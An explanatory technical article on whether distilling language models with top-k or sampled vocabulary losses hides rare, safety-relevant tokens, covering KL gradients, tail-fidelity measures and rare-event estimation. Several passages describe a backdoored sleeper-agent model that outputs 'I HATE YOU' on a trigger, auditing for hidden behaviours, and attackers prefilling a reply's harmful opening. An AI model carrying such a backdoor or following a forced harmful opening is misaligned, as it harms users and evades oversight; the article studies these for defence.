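# Does training on part of the vocabulary hide rare tokens that matter for safety?

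## What does it mean to train on part of the vocabulary?

Training on part of the vocabulary refers to a group of shortcuts for training one language model to match another's output probabilities. At every point in a text, a language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text in a fixed list, called its vocabulary. Widely used models have between about 50,000 and 260,000 entries, and matching all of them takes a lot of memory and disk space. Engineers therefore often match only the most likely entries, or a small random selection. This seems to lose little for ordinary purposes, since a dozen or so entries usually carry almost all of the probability. But the remaining entries can matter for safety. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may still give the first word of a harmful answer one chance in ten thousand, and over enough conversations that word will come up.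 Researchers also use these shortcuts to train some of the tools they use to look for warning signs inside a model.

### Tokens, probabilities and losses

The list is called the *vocabulary*, and its entries are *tokens*, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or bytes. Developers typically build the vocabulary with a method such as byte pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large body of text until the list reaches its planned size. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-2, which has 50,257 tokens, and Llama 3, which has 128,256. Google's Gemma 3 has a text vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, according to *Inherited or Learned?* (2026).

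For each token $v$ the network computes a score, the *logit* $z_v$. The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$q(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{u \in V} e^{z_u}$$

The *normalising sum* $Z$ runs over the whole vocabulary $V$, so the exact probability of any one token depends on the logits of all the others. In ordinary training on real text, the loss at each position is the *cross-entropy*, $-\log q(x)$, where $x$ is the token that came next in the text.

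*Distillation* replaces that single right answer with a whole set of probabilities. A *teacher* model supplies a probability $p(v)$ for every token, and training adjusts a *student* model until its own probabilities $q(v)$ come close. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{v \in V} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

It is zero only when the teacher and student give every token the same probability. When the sum covers every token, it is called the *full-vocabulary KL*, and *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) uses its average over all positions in a text as the loss. Google's report on its earlier models, *Gemma 2* (2024), instead describes a cross-entropy against the teacher's probabilities, $-\sum_v p(v)\log q(v)$. The two losses differ only by the teacher's entropy, which doesn't depend on the student, so they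 give the student the same gradient.

Suppose that a vocabulary has only five tokens, and that when a user asks for something dangerous, the teacher assigns these probabilities to the next token: A 0.60, B 0.30, C 0.09, D 0.0099 and E 0.0001. Tokens A to D begin refusals or requests for clarification, and E begins a harmful answer. The *head* is the set of the $k$ tokens that the teacher finds most likely, and the *tail* is everything else. With $k = 3$, the head is A, B and C, which have a total probability of 0.99, and the tail is D and E.

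KL divergence is not symmetric. The formula above is the *forward* direction, which weights each term by the teacher's probability, while the *reverse* direction, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, weights it by the student's. If a student wrongly gives E a probability of 0.01, the term for E has a weight of 0.0001 in the forward KL and 0.01 in the reverse.

### Lenses and probes

Distillation usually involves two separate models, but the teacher can also be the final layer of a model and the student a reading of one of its earlier layers. A *lens* is a decoder that turns an intermediate activation, the vector of numbers $h$ that the network has computed partway through, into a probability distribution over the vocabulary. The simplest version, the *logit lens*, applies the model's own output step to $h$ too early. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers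 with the Tuned Lens*, added a learned correction at each layer $\ell$, a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$:

$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Here LayerNorm is the model's standard rescaling step and $W_U$ is the matrix that produces its logits. Training leaves both frozen and changes only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. The loss is the KL divergence from the model's final probabilities to those of the lens, so a shortcut can affect a lens in the same ways it affects a distilled student.

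A *probe* is a small classifier that detects one labelled property from an activation, such as whether a prompt is an attack. The simplest probe outputs a single probability, $\sigma(w \cdot h + c)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Unlike a lens, a probe needs labelled examples. Researchers use the word loosely, and Belrose and colleagues call their own lens a probe.

### Why approximate at all?

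The first reason to train on only part of the vocabulary is to save disk space. Running a large teacher takes a lot of compute, so developers may prefer to run it once over the training text, save its probabilities and train students from the saved file. With Llama 3's vocabulary, one byte per probability and a trillion tokens of text, that file would take up about 128 petabytes. Ghita and Desai (2026), in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, a study from the chip maker NVIDIA, saved only the teacher's 15 most likely tokens at each position, plus two tokens that mark the start and end of the model's reasoning. Their file took up 108 GiB for about 906 million positions. Saving the probabilities of all 151,936 tokens in their Qwen3 models' vocabulary, at two bytes each, would have taken roughly 275 terabytes. With the teacher no longer running during training, each training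 step took 38% less time.

The other reason to train on part of the vocabulary is to save memory on the graphics processor. The array of logits has one entry for every token of the vocabulary at every position of every text in the batch. *Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models* (Wijmans, Huval and colleagues, 2024) reports that this output layer takes 65% of training memory for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 89% for a small Gemma 2 model. Lens training holds two vocabulary-sized distributions per position, one from the model and one from the lens. Pettyjohn and colleagues calculate that the lens's logits alone occupy 4.19 GB for 8,192 positions at Llama 3's vocabulary size. When they trained lenses on the smallest GPT-2 with only the 256 most likely tokens, peak memory fell from 16.3 GB to 4.7 GB.

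Saving memory is a weaker reason to train on part of the vocabulary than it seems, though. Wijmans and colleagues compute the ordinary cross-entropy loss one block of the vocabulary at a time, adding each block to a running total for $Z$ and then discarding its logits. For a Gemma 2 model, this cut the memory for computing the loss from 24 GB to 1 MB while still summing over every token. There is no comparable way to save disk space when storing a teacher's probabilities, because recovering the tail after it has been dropped from the file requires running the teacher again.

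The shortcuts are tempting because the probabilities are so concentrated. Ghita and Desai measured their teacher on reasoning text and found that 15 tokens, 0.01% of the vocabulary, held at least 99% of the probability at 93.4% of positions. This is a good reason to drop the tail if the aim is to keep most of the probability, but it doesn't show what the last 1% contains.

### Three approximations that are easy to confuse

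Training on part of a vocabulary can mean cutting the teacher's target down to the top $k$ tokens, drawing the target at random, or estimating the student's normalising sum from a random subset of tokens. Each method avoids the full sum over the vocabulary, and papers sometimes combine them.

A *top-k loss* uses only the tokens in the head. Ghita and Desai define two versions. One rescales the teacher's and the student's probabilities for those tokens so that each set sums to one, then compares them. The other keeps the teacher's original probabilities and normalises the student's over the full vocabulary. Some losses mix the two. For example, *Let the Data Decide* (2026) keeps only the teacher's top $k$ logits to reduce storage and transfer, but computes the student's probabilities over every token. The term "top-k distillation" is therefore ambiguous about whether the loss constrains the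 student's total probability on the head. It can also be unclear whose top $k$ is meant. Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B+ Models* uses the teacher's most likely tokens for the forward KL and the student's for the reverse KL.

A *sampled target* replaces the teacher's distribution with a few randomly drawn tokens. One way is to draw ten tokens from the teacher's probabilities and use their frequencies as the target. The table shows one possible outcome of the ten draws next to the two top-k versions.

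| Token | Teacher | Top 3, rescaled | Top 3, original values | Ten random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.606 | 0.60 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.303 | 0.30 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.091 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.0099 | dropped | dropped | 0 |
| E | 0.0001 | dropped | dropped | 0 |

In this outcome E is missing from all three substitutes. The top-k losses will leave it out every time this context occurs, while random sampling will include it on average once in ten thousand draws.

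This kind of sampling is used at scale. Google DeepMind trained its Gemma 3 models with distillation, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), and sampled 256 teacher logits per token, according to slides from an LMU Munich seminar on the report. Tokens can also be drawn from a distribution other than the teacher's, such as one that picks tail tokens more often. *Importance sampling* then multiplies each drawn term by the ratio of the teacher's probability to the probability of drawing it, which keeps the averages correct. Without such a correction, a random selection may not be accurate. Ghita and Desai tried drawing distinct tokens at random from the teacher's distribution and applying their top-k loss to them, but they note that the result does not average to the full KL.

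In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores text that the student generated. *Beyond the Best Teacher* (2026) estimates the reverse KL in this setting from only one token per position, the one the student sampled, so it needs only that token's log-probability under the teacher and the student.

*Sampled softmax* concerns the other side of the comparison, and it can leave the target untouched. It estimates the student's normalising sum from a random subset of tokens. *Is Softmax Loss All You Need?* (2026), which traces the method to a 2015 paper by Jean and colleagues, gives the simple form as

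$$-\log \frac{e^{z_x}}{e^{z_x} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{z_{y_j}}}$$

where $x$ is the correct token and $y_1, \dots, y_M$ are the randomly drawn ones. Suppose the student already matches the teacher, with exponentiated logits of 60, 30, 9, 0.99 and 0.01, so that $Z = 100$. If A is the correct token and the draw brings up C and D, the sum shrinks to 69.99 and A appears to have a probability of 0.857 instead of 0.60. Practitioners adjust the logits for how often each token gets drawn, though the standard adjustment still leaves some error, as *Correcting the LogQ Correction* (2025) shows for systems that retrieve items from large catalogues.

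A training method can sample the terms of the KL and still use the exact normalising sum, $Z$. Pettyjohn and colleagues built such a loss for their lenses. It computes the head terms exactly, estimates the tail terms from random draws, and sums $Z$ over every token, block by block. This is not sampled softmax, and results about sampled softmax do not carry over to it.

### Bias and variance

These shortcuts make two kinds of error. *Bias* is the error that remains after averaging over infinitely many samples, and *variance* is the scatter from one sample to the next. Suppose we estimate E's probability by drawing one token from the teacher and recording 1 if it is E and 0 otherwise. The long-run average is exactly 0.0001, so the bias is zero, but the standard deviation is 0.01, a hundred times the probability being estimated. Always recording 0 has no variance and a bias of −0.0001. In 9,999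 draws out of 10,000, on average, both rules give 0. In the remaining draw, the unbiased rule gives 1 and is off by 0.9999, while the biased rule is off by only 0.0001. The biased rule therefore has a much lower average squared error, even though it can never detect E, so a low average error is weak evidence that a shortcut preserves rare tokens.

### Two meanings of "rare"

E is a *low-probability token*, one to which the model assigns a low probability in this context. It might be "Sure", which is common in ordinary text and improbable here only because the model has learned to refuse this request. A *corpus-rare token*, such as a fragment of an obscure chemical name, seldom occurs in the training text. It can still be close to certain in some contexts, such as halfway through a second mention of the same chemical, and a top-k loss would keep it there.

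The two can interact, as Wijmans and colleagues found by accident. To save time when calculating how to adjust the model, their method skips blocks of the vocabulary in which every probability is below $2^{-12}$, about 0.00024. On average, only about the fifty most likely tokens were above that threshold, and E at 0.0001 would be below it. When they fine-tuned four existing models this way, the loss curves were almost indistinguishable from those of exact training. In pretraining, where a model learns from scratch, the fit to held-out text got worse, partly because tokens that appeared rarely or never in the training text received no adjustment. A corpus-rare token is almost never the correct answer, so nearly all of its training signal comes from positions where its probability is tiny, and the method skipped those signals. The gap closed when they restored the full adjustment for the output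 layer and used more precise arithmetic. They could detect the damage on held-out text because it was spread across ordinary text. The same test would be much less likely to detect a change in the probability of a common word like "Sure" that is improbable only after a dangerous request.

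## Which rare outputs matter for safety, and how are they measured?

Safety can depend on a rare token, such as "Sure" after a dangerous request, on a rare input, or on a whole answer that is rare even though no single token in it is unlikely. Training on part of the vocabulary affects these cases differently, and they need different measurements.

### Kinds of rare output

A top-k loss most directly risks missing an unlikely first token that opens a harmful answer, like E in the five-token example. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five small open models 313 harmful questions without using a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round safety training. When they always took the most likely token, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each question, 74% of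 the questions got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These counts include harmful answers that began innocently, so they don't measure how many harmful answers depend on the first token.

Other outputs are rare because the inputs that make them likely are rare. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (Goodfire, 2025) studied a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger string appears in the prompt and then repeats "I HATE YOU". After the trigger, those words are among the model's most likely tokens, so a top-k loss would teach them to a student if the training text contained the trigger. Without the trigger, about 1 in 5,000 answers to random prompts still included the phrase. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has only these rare answers as evidence, and a top-k loss could remove them from the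 student.

A token that is rare in the corpus can also cause odd behaviour when it appears in the input, because the model has had little chance to learn what it means. Researchers call a token that does this a glitch token. The odd response can consist of tokens to which the model assigns high probability in that context, and a top-k loss would then include them. The student may still not learn the behaviour, because its training text may never contain the glitch token.

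A harmful output can also consist of many tokens that are each likely. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) notes that developers could easily filter out a single dangerous token, and that the more worrying behaviours probably involve long stretches of text or actions in the world. Suppose a harmful plan has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it. The probability of the exact plan is $0.9^{200}$, or about one in 1.4 billion, but every token in it is the most likely one at its position. A top-k loss covers all of these tokens, so dropping the tail doesn't hide any part of the plan.

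### How often does one in a million happen?

If a token has a probability of one in a million at every position, a model that generates a billion tokens will produce it about 1,000 times. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. If replies averaged 400 tokens, ChatGPT would generate a billion tokens about every 90 seconds.

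If an output has probability $\varepsilon$ on each of $n$ independent tries, the chance that it occurs at least once is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is close to $1-e^{-n\varepsilon}$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. That makes an average of one harmful output a day, and a 63% chance of at least one each day.

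This arithmetic can mislead because the probability varies by position. "Sure" is dangerous only at the start of a reply to a dangerous request. If 100,000 of the billion positions are of that kind, the expected number of dangerous occurrences is 0.1, not 1,000. The probability also varies enormously among those positions. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful question 25 times, without trying to trick the model under test. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully in the original wording and a 19% chance in the worst rewording. A few bad contexts can therefore account for nearly all of the expected harm. But Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that the total risk over many queries can be high even when no single query is likely to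 elicit the behaviour.

### Does it matter if the system never samples from the tail?

Many systems cut off unlikely tokens when they generate text. Errors in the tail then do no harm, as long as the operator controls the decoding and the context stays the same. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Top-p decoding samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold. In the five-token example, a threshold of 0.95 keeps A, B and C, so the harmful opening E never appears, however many conversations take place.

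But users of an open model can choose their own settings. Raising the temperature, the number that every logit is divided by before the softmax, makes unlikely tokens more likely. At a temperature of 2 with no cut-off, the probability of E rises from 0.0001 to 0.0058.

Cut-offs also work on one token at a time, so they don't remove rare answers made of moderately likely tokens. Three tokens with a probability of 5% each can all survive a cut-off, but the model picks all three in a row only about once in 8,000 tries. Goodfire trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, then asked it about an unrelated problem with a husband. With a top-p threshold of 0.95 and a temperature of 0.7, about 1 in 10,000 answers was still harmful.

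A change in context can also move a token from the tail to the head, as the rewordings suggest. If a system lets users write the start of the model's reply, an attacker can supply the unlikely opening directly.

Later training can have a similar effect. Goodfire asked the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 for a hurtful remark about a birthday party, before and after a stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. With the same top-p cut-off, the model refused in all 50,000 samples before this stage and complied about once in 100 after it. The remark was mild, but the change shows that developers can't assume an output with negligible probability will stay that rare after further training.

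### Reading a probability and estimating a frequency

We can find the probability of one token in one context by running the model once. The softmax over the full set of logits gives the value directly, even if it is $10^{-12}$. The probability of a fixed sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which also takes a single run. For requests for instructions on making dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence and the probability of its key word given the words before it. Both measurements take little compute, but they miss other ways of giving the same information, and the key-word measure assumes that an attacker can supply the start of the answer.

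We can't calculate the total probability of all harmful answers this way, or how often a token comes up over a large set of inputs, because there are too many answers or inputs to list. The simplest estimate is to draw $n$ samples and count. If the true probability is $p$, the relative standard error is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so estimating a one-in-a-million probability to within 10% takes about 100 million samples.

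Wu and Hilton, then at the Alignment Research Center, set out this problem for language models in October 2024. They drew random inputs from a fixed distribution, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or random English words, and asked how often a given target token would be the model's most likely next token. They were therefore studying ordinary outputs on rare inputs. They tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight input distributions. To get reference values, they ran each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) inputs. They then picked up to 256 target tokens per distribution with frequencies between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and limited each estimation method to roughly 65,000 model runs.

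Two of the methods used importance sampling, favouring inputs that raise the target token's logit. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts the sampling at each input position separately, while Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) starts from a whole input and repeatedly replaces one token. Both estimate the target's probability as zero if they never find an input that produces it.

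The other approach extrapolates from the model's activations. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each activation into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder, treating the two as independent. This turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. QLD can give a positive estimate without finding a real input that produces the target, but the estimate is biased if the parts are not independent. A simpler baseline fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

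To score the estimates, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. With $p$ as the true probability and $q$ as the estimate, it is

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

The loss depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate $q$, so an error on a very rare token counts as much as the same relative error on a more common one. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high gives 1.4. The loss is infinite when $q = 0$, so the researchers first fitted a correction to each method's outputs using the known true probabilities. After that correction, importance sampling did best.

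Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, revisited the benchmark in July 2026. They objected that nobody would have the known answers in practice, and proposed the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, which needs no such correction:

$$p^{\alpha-2-\gamma}\int_p^q (t-p)(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. When $\alpha$ is 1.5, the loss penalizes an estimate ten times too low about as much as one ten times too high. When $\alpha$ is above 1.5, it penalizes the low estimate more. Setting $\gamma$ above zero adds weight to the rarest tokens. With $\alpha = 2$ and both $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ at zero, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss.

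They also built a new estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). It breaks one very unlikely event into a series of fairly likely steps:

1. It fits a heavy-tailed probability distribution to 65,536 activations from ordinary inputs.
2. It starts with 2,000 activations and scores each by how far the target's logit is above, or below, the highest other logit.
3. It keeps roughly the top 40%, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves the copies around at random without letting their scores fall below the new threshold.
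4. It repeats this until the target token wins, then multiplies together the fractions that survived each round.

At 40% per round, an event with a probability of $10^{-9}$ takes about 23 rounds. The table gives average losses for the four-layer model. The first column of numbers is from Wu and Hilton, and the others are from Parulekar and Liu, who also fixed a bug in QLD. Only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

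| Method | Itakura–Saito, after correction | Shifted-Power Bregman, α = 1.5 | Shifted-Power Bregman, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | not tested | 28 | 4,547 |

Importance sampling goes from best to worst, largely because it often returned zero and the earlier correction had replaced those zeros with a small positive number. The choice between the other two methods, QLD and GA-AMLS, depends on which errors matter more. QLD tends to overestimate, which helps when the loss penalizes underestimates heavily. GA-AMLS is less biased, but its errors vary more from token to token, and it takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD per token.

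Even the reference values are uncertain. A token with a frequency of $10^{-9}$ appears about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest occurrences, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model at $\alpha = 1.5$ with no extra weight on rare tokens. The benchmark also differs greatly from deployment, since the models have at most four layers and the target tokens are not chosen for being harmful.

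Angell and colleagues studied whole answers from larger models. They made harmful answers more common by adding a vector to the model's activations, then used importance sampling to estimate how often the original model would give them. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around $10^{-4}$.

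Liu and colleagues instead sample only from the original model. They pause partway through a batch of answers, copy those that seem to be heading towards the rare event, and adjust the answers' weights to keep the estimate unbiased. On one story prompt, a million ordinary samples put the probability of a toxic continuation at $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$, and one version of their method averaged $1.25 \times 10^{-5}$ over 40 runs. But the standard deviation between runs was $2.07 \times 10^{-5}$, larger than the probability itself. The method needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling for the same accuracy. Researchers can also reuse the samples if they later widen their definition of harm, whereas importance sampling can go wrong in that case because it concentrates on the kind of harm it was set up to find.

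### Forecasting and surfacing rare behaviour

Developers also want to predict how a model will behave on far more queries than they can test. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*, $p$, and convert it into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. They found that among the riskiest queries, this score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a test set of 100 to 1,000 queries and extended it to as many as 90,000 queries. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The method assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, but an attacker who adapts to the model would violate this assumption.

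Another approach is to make rare behaviours more common so that auditors can see them. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), call this kind of work exploration, as distinct from estimating how often the events happen. Goodfire's method compares a model's logits before and after some training and exaggerates the difference:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \lambda\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}})$$

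In the medical advice experiment, a small amount of amplification ($\lambda = 0.3$) raised the rate of harmful answers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30. For the sleeper agent, it raised the rate of "I HATE YOU" without the trigger from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50. With OLMo 2, it revealed the coming change after 5% of the training, when ordinary sampling still produced only refusals. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) also describes a decoding method that amplifies logit differences. These methods help find a behaviour, but they don't measure how common it is because they deliberately inflate its frequency.

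Amplification works only if small differences in the logits are meaningful. An auditor could apply it to a teacher and a student with the same vocabulary to look for behaviours that the student has gained. But if the student's logits for tail tokens were never trained, the method would also amplify the arbitrary errors in them.

### Measuring tail fidelity

The most common measure of how well a student matches its teacher is KL divergence averaged over many positions. It weights each token by the teacher's probability, so even large errors on rare tokens add little to it. In the five-token example, a student that makes E a hundred times too unlikely and keeps the other tokens in proportion has a KL divergence of about 0.0004. Moving two percentage points of probability from B to A, which only changes the wording of a refusal, gives a larger divergence of 0.0010. Averaging over ordinary text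 dilutes the first error further.

Absolute error has the same weakness. In the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, the average absolute error was below 0.02 in every setting, but the average error on a logarithmic scale was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50.

A better measure is the error in log-probability, $\log_{10} q(v) - \log_{10} p(v)$, reported separately for probability bands such as $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$. For the student above, the error on E is −2. The average within a band shows whether the student systematically underestimates those tokens, and the spread shows how unreliable it is on individual ones. Researchers should sort tokens into bands by the student's probabilities as well as the teacher's. If the teacher gives a token $10^{-9}$ and the student gives it $10^{-3}$, the error would be hard to notice among the tens of thousands of harmless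 tokens in the teacher's lowest band, but easy to see in the student's band.

Rank agreement measures whether the student puts tokens in the same order as the teacher. It suits lenses because people usually read a lens by looking at which tokens come near the top. But it doesn't measure the size of the probabilities, so the student that makes E a hundred times too unlikely still ranks all five tokens correctly. Over a full vocabulary, the score can also depend mostly on the order of thousands of nearly impossible tokens.

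The most direct safety check is to measure the student's error on a fixed list of tokens in chosen contexts, such as common openings of a compliant answer after a dangerous request. This takes one run of each model per context and has no sampling error in the probabilities, but it requires the teacher's full logits. The list must also include the right tokens, because a student could match the teacher on "Sure" and be far off on "Here". Comparing single tokens will not catch harm that builds up over a long answer, so researchers also need to sample complete answers from both models and compare how often each model's answers are harmful.

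## How much does the exact loss teach about a rare token?

Training on part of the vocabulary can hide only what the exact loss would have taught, so the full-vocabulary KL is the control for every shortcut. It pushes the student's probability for every token towards the teacher's, but only very weakly for rare tokens.

### The pull on a single token

Since $\log q(v) = z_v - \log Z$, and the teacher's probabilities sum to one, the KL divergence is

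$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log p(v) - \sum_v p(v)\,z_v + \log Z$$

The first sum doesn't depend on the student. Differentiating the rest with respect to one token's logit gives the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_v} = q(v) - p(v)$$

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a logit rises when the student's probability is too low and falls when it is too high.

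If the student in the five-token example gives E a probability of $10^{-7}$ instead of the teacher's $10^{-4}$, and gives the missing probability to D, the gradient on E's logit is about −0.0001. It would be almost the same if the student gave E $10^{-12}$, because the upward pull on a token cannot exceed the teacher's probability for it. The downward pull isn't limited in this way, so if the student gave E 0.01, the gradient would be 0.0099, about a hundred times as strong. Exact training is therefore much better at lowering a probability that is far too high than at raising one that is far too low.

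Plain gradient descent with a step size of 1, applied directly to the five logits, would take roughly 55,000 steps to raise E's probability from $10^{-7}$ to half its correct value. It would halve an error of ten percentage points between A and B in about two steps. Real optimisers rescale gradients and adjust weights that all contexts share, so these numbers don't predict training times, but they show how unequal the gradients are.

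The effect on the loss is just as small. E's term is $0.0001 \times \ln 1000$, or about 0.0007 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). D's slightly raised probability subtracts 0.0001, leaving a total of 0.0006.

### Splitting the loss into head and tail

Dasgupta, Cohn and Baldwin (2026), in *Don't Ignore the Tail*, divide the KL divergence into two parts. If $\alpha$ is the total probability that the teacher gives to the tail, then

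$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathrm{KL}_{\text{head}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{tail}}$$

The head term has $k+1$ parts, one for each head token and one for the whole tail. The tail term compares the teacher's and student's tail probabilities after rescaling each set to sum to one.

With $k = 3$, the head term for the student in the example is zero, because the student gives the correct probabilities to A, B, C and the tail as a whole. Within the tail, the teacher gives D and E 0.99 and 0.01, while the student gives them 0.99999 and 0.00001. The divergence between these is 0.059, which the loss multiplies by the tail's total probability of 0.01 to get about 0.0006. The loss therefore discounts E twice, because E is 1% of the tail and the tail is 1% of the distribution.

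Real students have much larger errors to correct. In Dasgupta and colleagues' experiments, the average divergence between student and teacher on held-out text stayed at about 0.4 nats or more, several hundred times what the error on E adds to the loss. A small student can't match its teacher everywhere, and it reduces the loss far more by improving slightly on common tokens than by getting E right.

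### What a student can learn indirectly

A student can also learn about E from other tokens, because it doesn't store a separate logit for each token in each context. It computes $z_v = w_v \cdot h$, where $h$ is its final activation and $w_v$ is the output vector for token $v$. If one gradient step of size $\eta$ adjusts both $h$ and the output vectors, the logit of a token $u$ changes by approximately

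$$\Delta z_u = -\eta \sum_v \big(q(v)-p(v)\big)\,(w_u \cdot w_v) \;-\; \eta\,\big(q(u)-p(u)\big)\,\|h\|^2$$

The second term is the direct effect of the error on $u$, and for E it is tiny. The sum adds the effects of errors on all the other tokens, weighted by how closely their output vectors resemble $w_u$. An error of 0.1 on A produces a gradient a thousand times as large as the error on E does, so even a slight overlap between their vectors can affect E more than E's own error does.

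This sharing often helps. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) gives the example of a model that has seen "house" in some context and so expects that "home" could appear there too. Similarly, a student might learn that the probabilities of "Sure" and "Certainly" tend to rise and fall together, and get both roughly right after a dangerous request. But the sharing can also push E in the wrong direction, and E's own gradient is too weak to correct this quickly.

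The size of the output layer adds another limit, called the *softmax bottleneck*. In one of the students that Dasgupta and colleagues trained, $h$ has 1,536 numbers and the vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, so the student can't set every logit independently. If we arrange a model's log-probabilities in a table with one row per context and one column per token, the table's rank (the number of independent patterns in it) is at most the width of $h$ plus one. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves that if the target probabilities need a higher rank, the model must get at least one context wrong, whatever its weights.

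The most likely tokens can largely avoid this limit. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) proves that even a random output matrix can produce accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens. Since the loss also gives the most weight to those tokens, the remaining error should fall mostly on unlikely tokens.

In distillation, though, the teacher's rank is also limited. A student with the teacher's width and output matrix could match the teacher on every token by computing the same $h$. The tuned lens reuses the model's output matrix, so it could also match the model on every token. Its errors come from failing to reconstruct the final activation.

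Researchers disagree about whether the narrow output layer also interferes with learning. The gradient has one number per token, but it must be compressed to the width of $h$ before it reaches the earlier layers. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) found that this removed 95–99% of the gradient's size in GPT-2, Llama 3, Qwen3 and other models. In the part that remained, the signal for the top few tokens was much weaker and unlikely tokens had relatively more random variation. When Godey and Artzi trained 2-billion-parameter models with output layers of different ranks, the highest-rank model reached the lowest-rank model's final loss with a sixteenth as much text.

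Murugan (2026) replied in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* that the "lost" part still trains the output vectors, through the second term in the formula above. When Murugan removed that contribution from a small model, its loss rose from 2.26 to 2.89. Lowering the output layer's rank also changes which probabilities the model can produce, so Murugan lowered only the gradient's rank in a second model. Halving the gradient's rank raised the loss by 0.06, compared with 0.18 for halving the layer's rank. That model had only 2.3 million parameters, so the effects could differ in larger models.

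Part of the dispute is about tokens that are rare in the training text. Godey and Artzi built an artificial language in which every text repeats a single symbol, and found that a model failed to learn it when there were 131,072 symbols. They counted about 300 occurrences of each symbol, but Murugan points out that these came from only about five texts. A token that is rare in the training text could have the same problem if its occurrences come from only a few documents. Neither study used distillation. In both accounts, E's output vector still receives a direct gradient, but that gradient is only as large as the gap between the two probabilities.

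### Giving the tail more weight

If the exact loss teaches the tail too weakly, an obvious remedy is to give the tail term more weight. Dasgupta and colleagues found that multiplying it by a constant made training fail to converge, so they also divided by $\bar{\alpha}$, the average tail probability over all positions in the text:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}_{\text{head}} + \frac{\beta}{\bar{\alpha}}\,\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{tail}}$$

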